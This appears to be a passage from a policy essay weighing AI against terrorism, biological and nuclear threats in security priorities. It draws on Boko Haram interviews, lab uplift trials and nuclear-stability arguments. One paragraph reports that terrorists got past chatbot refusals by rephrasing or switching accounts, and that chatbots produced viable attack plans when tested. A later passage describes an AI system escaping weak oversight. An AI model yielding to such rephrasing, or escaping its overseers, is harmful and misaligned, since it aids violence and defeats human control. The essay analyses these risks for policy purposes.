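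The process is only partly complete for AI. Prominent people have declared AI a threat to humanity's existence, and much of the public is uneasy. Members of Congress have proposed a mandatory "kill switch" for AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed halting advanced AI development, but Congress has passed neither proposal.

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Warrantless monitoring after 2001 had all three. A law requiring approval for every new AI model would have the first two, but not the third if Congress debated and passed it.

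They also warn that such measures tend to expand. A government that wanted to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it would have to restrict models that anyone can download, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps later the publication of research. The delay might last only a few months, since rivals catch up quickly. In the 1990s American officials restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. They eventually gave up most of these controls, and encryption later protected online shopping and banking.

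But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair software. The encryption case also turned out well partly because the danger was modest, and few people would use it to argue for publishing instructions for making a new pathogen.

### Races, secrecy and company influence

Ranking AI first can also make governments less careful. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk has helped companies put AI into military systems that would fail established safety tests. The paper contrasts this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. He thought experts should measure a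 risk and leave elected governments to decide how much of it to accept.

Khlaaf and West are right that an arms race does not require abandoning safety limits, but their account of the Cold War is rather generous. American officials lowered their standards then, too, because they thought they were in a race. The government exploded nuclear weapons in the open air in Nevada until 1962 and assured people living downwind that they were safe.

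Companies can also gain from alarm about AI. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would leave a few firms in control. Klippenstein thinks the critics may be right, but notes that LeCun and the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng favor freely downloadable models, which strict licensing would hurt. Klippenstein also expects that once AI counts as a national security matter, officials will treat it as too important for the public to interfere with. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complains that presenting AI as either apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich.

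A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a motive to exaggerate. Tobacco companies had a strong motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, and if one had admitted that it does, people should have listened. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to deliver his warning, so profit does not explain it very well.

These harms don't favor the established threats either, because governments have exaggerated those threats too, with worse results. Fearing proliferation and terrorism, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, largely over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that Iraq did not have. By conservative counts, the war killed more than 100,000 civilians. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but the next year satellite photographs led the CIA to cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The United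 States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and about 400 of a later version remain in their silos.

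## Does AI replace the older threats or work through them?

Many analysts think AI mostly changes what existing adversaries can do. They call it a threat multiplier, meaning something that makes existing threats more likely or worse without being a separate adversary. For this reason, they see a false choice when people debating security priorities treat AI as competing with terrorism and nuclear weapons for the same money, as they often do.

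FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, builds the idea into a standard formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI may raise all three terms at once by helping attackers, adding opaque software to important systems, and leaving less time to respond. If each term rose by a quarter, the risk would nearly double (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95).

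But AI can make an older threat only slightly worse. If it had made terrorists 20 percent deadlier in 2025, they would have killed about 1,100 more people worldwide, and governments could have offset the increase by preventing one attack in six. If AI instead let a small group kill a million people, even one such attack a century would average 10,000 deaths a year. AI would be working through terrorists in both cases, but only the second would give governments much reason to rearrange their security budgets.

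### Cheap weapons and small groups

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, made the case for the second possibility in *Strategic Terrorism* (Myhrvold, 2013), well before modern chatbots. He observed that deadlier weapons used to require more money and industry. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. Only states could afford to kill on that scale, and their leaders had to expect retaliation. Myhrvold argued that this was no longer true because biotechnology would let a small trained team with cheap equipment make something worse than a nuclear bomb. Threats of retaliation would do little to deter a group with no territory.

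Myhrvold measured attacks on a scale where an attack of magnitude M kills 10^M people, which puts September 11 at about 3.5 and Hiroshima at about 5. He wanted governments to treat anything that could reach 5 as "strategic" terrorism and handle it separately from bombings and shootings.

Later events have weakened some of his claims. He wrote that an optimist might give terrorists another decade to use a nuclear weapon, but none had done so by 2023. He expected attacks like September 11 to become more frequent, but no attack close to that size has hit the United States or Europe since. He also wrote that no recent war of conquest had permanently gained territory, eight months before Russia annexed Crimea. His most important forecast was that somebody would almost certainly create a biological weapon able to kill millions or billions by 2033.

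Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with scientists and plenty of money, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 12 people by Myhrvold's count. It also reportedly released biological agents on four other occasions without hurting anyone. Myhrvold concluded that a slightly more competent group could have done far worse. A skeptic could answer that if a group with those resources kept failing, such attacks must be very hard to carry out. AI would matter a great deal if Aum lacked good advice, but much less if it lacked hands-on skill and competent management.

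### What Boko Haram did with chatbots

At least one terrorist movement now takes advice from AI. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) writes that former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, described using AI for years before they were interviewed in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. The underlying study drew on 57 interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

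Both main factions of Boko Haram had special units that put commanders' questions to chatbots and passed the answers down. The questions covered captured equipment, explosives, planning and what had gone wrong in earlier raids. Foreign jihadists, some with links to ISIS, trained selected commanders, and one session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter said, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Another said the group once sent 200 men into battle and lost 60, but later learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough.

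The interviews are good evidence that Boko Haram uses AI, but weaker evidence that AI has made it deadlier. The study does not measure that effect. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so some accounts are presumably second-hand. Commanders who had just lost 60 men might have tried smaller units even without consulting a chatbot.

The number of attacks doesn't settle the question either. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that the ISIS-aligned faction carried out 92 attacks in 2025, up from 20 the year before. But foreign trainers had been teaching its commanders to use AI since 2023, so AI alone can't easily explain why attacks jumped in 2025.

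In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, July 2026), Subrahmanian expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, without a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks. Untrained people often panic or make mistakes, and a large operation needs money, trust and experience that a chatbot can't supply. A modest improvement could still lead to deaths, especially where a group already attacks often.

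Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, are more skeptical. They argue that terrorists adopt new ways of communicating early but usually attack with whatever is cheap and at hand. The Provisional IRA, for example, used a pocket timer made to remind drivers about parking meters. In a note, they cite Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not seem to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it. Juelich's interviews contradict that for at least one movement. Researchers who mainly watch online propaganda could easily have missed its use in camps in northeastern Nigeria.

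AI companies' safeguards have only partly helped. The former members said that chatbots sometimes refused their requests, and that trained users rephrased them or switched accounts. According to Juelich, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its staff asked. Even perfect safeguards at the large companies would not cover the models that anyone can download. Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generating models on the Hugging Face platform on one day in May 2026, though most are surely much weaker than the leading chatbots.

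Police and intelligence agencies can also use AI, for instance to transcribe and translate intercepted calls. It is much less useful for predicting who will become a terrorist. Suppose a program scans 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning attacks, and correctly classifies 99 percent of both the plotters and the innocent. It will catch 99 of the plotters but also flag about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand of the people it flags will be planning an attack.

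### AI as a reason for violence

AI can also lead to violence by people who never use it. In April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Investigators said the suspect had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

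In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) uses these cases to argue that AI can create the grievances that lead to political violence. People may lose their jobs, be refused benefits by an algorithm or see a data center raise their power bills. Often no single person made the decision that hurt them, which Veilleux-Lepage calls an "accountability gap". Their anger may turn toward whoever is visible, such as an executive, a local politician or a researcher. AI is also spreading faster than courts, regulators and retraining programs can adapt, so people may conclude that they have no peaceful remedy.

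Hundreds of millions of people have such complaints, but fewer than a handful are accused of acting on them violently. Veilleux-Lepage accepts this and claims only that grievance is necessary for such violence, not sufficient. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying likely targets than for predicting the number of attacks. It also fits poorly with the idea of AI as a threat multiplier, because these attackers might not have become adversaries without AI. Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating critics of AI as potential terrorists would probably make the problem worse, since most have legitimate concerns and some would think they had lost another peaceful way to pursue them.

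### Biological weapons

If AI lets small groups kill on the scale Myhrvold feared, it will most plausibly do so through biology. A chatbot can supply information and might help a beginner work out why an experiment failed. It is still unclear how far that makes up for a lack of materials, equipment and practical skill.

An early test, a 2024 RAND exercise cited by Veilleux-Lepage, covered only planning. Teams using language models produced plans for biological attacks that were not significantly different from those of teams using only the internet.

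Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a later trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that is not statistically significant.

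This is the best public evidence that AI did not turn beginners into capable biologists in 2025. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the chance of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from a small hindrance to a large benefit.

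The trial also tested novices, who may not be the greatest threat. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a government biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Someone like that already has the practical skills, and AI could help with tasks outside their specialty.

Models have also improved much since mid-2025. In September 2026 Anthropic said it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which covers help with known kinds of weapons. In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. These are a company's precautionary judgments about its own products, so they do not show that an attack has become easier. Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of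 a sudden jump in ability. Governments would learn more from a repeat of the laboratory trial with late-2026 models and some trained participants than from another written exam for chatbots.

Intent is a separate limit on biological attacks. Subrahmanian points out that most terrorist groups want political results and have supporters they would rather not infect. The exceptions are cults and what the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists, people who want society to collapse. They are few, and most have little training. Better AI helps them more than it helps a group that has decided against biological weapons, so the number of terrorist groups is a poor measure of the biological danger.

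### Nuclear weapons

In a study at King's College London, language models playing out international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that such experiments test a decision no leader will hand over to AI. Nobody has data from real nuclear wars to train a model on, and an enemy might trick the model with false inputs. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision. Politicians are also usually too confident in their own judgment to give up their most important decision.

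The commentary cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Public contracting documents are an unlikely place to find such a secret, but the conclusion is probably right. It has some historical support. In the 1980s the Soviet Union considered a system that would retaliate automatically if a first strike killed its leaders, but the system it built, Perimeter, left the last step to officers in a bunker.

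A machine can influence a launch decision without making it. In 2026, a false report about a Chinese ship set off military planning even though humans were in charge throughout. AI Frontiers expects AI to make war more likely by confusing leaders in this way, intensifying arms races and leaving less time to decide.

China has deterred the United States for decades with far fewer nuclear warheads, and now has about 16 percent as many. In an AI arms race, governments may not tolerate being that far behind if they think the leader could stay ahead forever. They also can't count an enemy's AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so they may assume the worst.

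The argument about time concerns boost-glide weapons, which fly low and maneuver toward their targets. According to the commentary, they use AI-enabled guidance and could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The danger is real but probably smaller than it sounds. Satellites can see the rocket launch that carries the glider, even if they can't tell where the weapon will land. A president whose submarines are safe can also wait to find out whether the warning is true.

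Submarines and mobile launchers therefore matter more than the speed of any one missile. AI could help an enemy find them by combing through satellite images and sonar recordings for patterns that people miss. Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has a 90 percent chance of locating each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of locating all eight is

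0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

To be 95 percent sure of finding all the submarines, the enemy would need a better than 99 percent chance of finding each one. It would also have to destroy them at almost the same moment, which should discourage an attack. But this calculation could understate the risk, because the chances may not be independent. A new kind of sensor that found one submarine might find every other submarine of the same design.

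Nobody has publicly demonstrated anything like this, but fear of it could do harm by itself. A government that suspected its forces were no longer hidden might build more warheads or plan to launch at the first warning of an attack. Humans would still make the decision, as AI Frontiers argues, but in worse conditions. People who work on nuclear stability therefore have good reason to understand AI, which doesn't require moving money away from their work.

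### What the multiplier view leaves out

Loss of control does not fit the multiplier view, because an AI system could act against its makers' wishes without a hostile government or terrorist group behind it. FAS describes how the terms of its formula could then overlap. Poor oversight is a vulnerability, but if it lets a powerful system escape, the system becomes the threat. A government that looked for AI only in the hands of known enemies would miss this danger, which would start inside a friendly company.

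Governments that reject the choice between AI and older threats as false still have to divide a budget. Glazzard and colleagues accept that AI works through existing adversaries, but they still rank the resulting threats. They think AI-enabled attacks by hostile states and criminal networks could be far more likely and damaging than AI-enabled terrorism, and that countering them deserves more money. They also point out that planning for hypothetical terrorist catastrophes takes time away from other counterterrorism work.

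Suppose a security service can fund one more team to deal with a violent group that has begun asking chatbots about disease. The team could watch the group, test the chatbots or help hospitals prepare for an outbreak. Watching the group protects against any attack it might try, including one with knives or trucks, but not against a stranger with the same idea. Testing the chatbots could hinder every group that uses them, but not one that downloads a different model. Preparing hospitals would help whether the outbreak came from terrorists, a laboratory accident or nature, though only after people had fallen ill.

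### Who should be in charge?

Governments face the same choice when they organize their agencies. Most intelligence work is organized by adversary. This suits the work because spies and informers report on people, and analysts who have followed a group for years can judge whether its interest in a new weapon is serious. But agencies organized this way tend to miss accidents, lone attackers and anything that several adversaries do at once. Boko Haram's training in AI came through foreign jihadist networks, so an analyst who covered only Nigeria might have taken it for a local oddity.

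An office organized by technology can spot such patterns and discuss them with companies in technical terms. But its staff may know what a model can do without knowing who would want to do it. An AI office will also tend to see AI as the root of every problem, and it may be slow to notice an attacker who has gone back to using a truck as a weapon. Because people and money move to whichever technology is getting attention, some offices will still exist after they are no longer needed.

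Organizing security priorities by type of harm, such as epidemics or power failures, works well for protection and recovery. A hospital needs backup power whether a storm, a missile or a hacker caused the outage. This approach does less to prevent deliberate attacks, because an enemy who finds the power grid well protected can attack the water supply instead, and the grid's defenders may count that as a success.

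Myhrvold suggested organizing by the size of the harm, with a separate command for attacks that could kill 100,000 people or more. Police methods that stop shootings may well be useless against an engineered disease. But investigators seldom know at the start how large a plot is. Some former Boko Haram members told Juelich they were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group used AI only for conventional attacks. Two offices would split that case, and the 9/11 Commission described what can happen when agencies divide a case and don't share what they know.

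Governments mix these arrangements. In 2021 the CIA created one center for China and another for technology and global problems such as climate change and disease, and moved its Iran and Korea centers back into regional groups. MI5 now has centers for terrorism, state threats and AI. Such a mix can work if people move between the offices and someone has the authority to decide which office leads when a case belongs to two.

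Myhrvold also proposed asking, for any serious danger, who is the most senior official working on it full-time. In 2013 he could find nobody senior doing so for large-scale terrorism, only scattered offices and important people who handled it alongside other duties. A government could reasonably assign AI-assisted terrorism to its existing counterterrorism chief and supply that person with technical staff. It should take the same approach to nuclear stability. But no existing adversary desk or emergency service would come across loss of control in its normal work, so that problem needs a small permanent team with its own access to advanced models. FAS likewise wants agencies to be able to check claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies' assurances.
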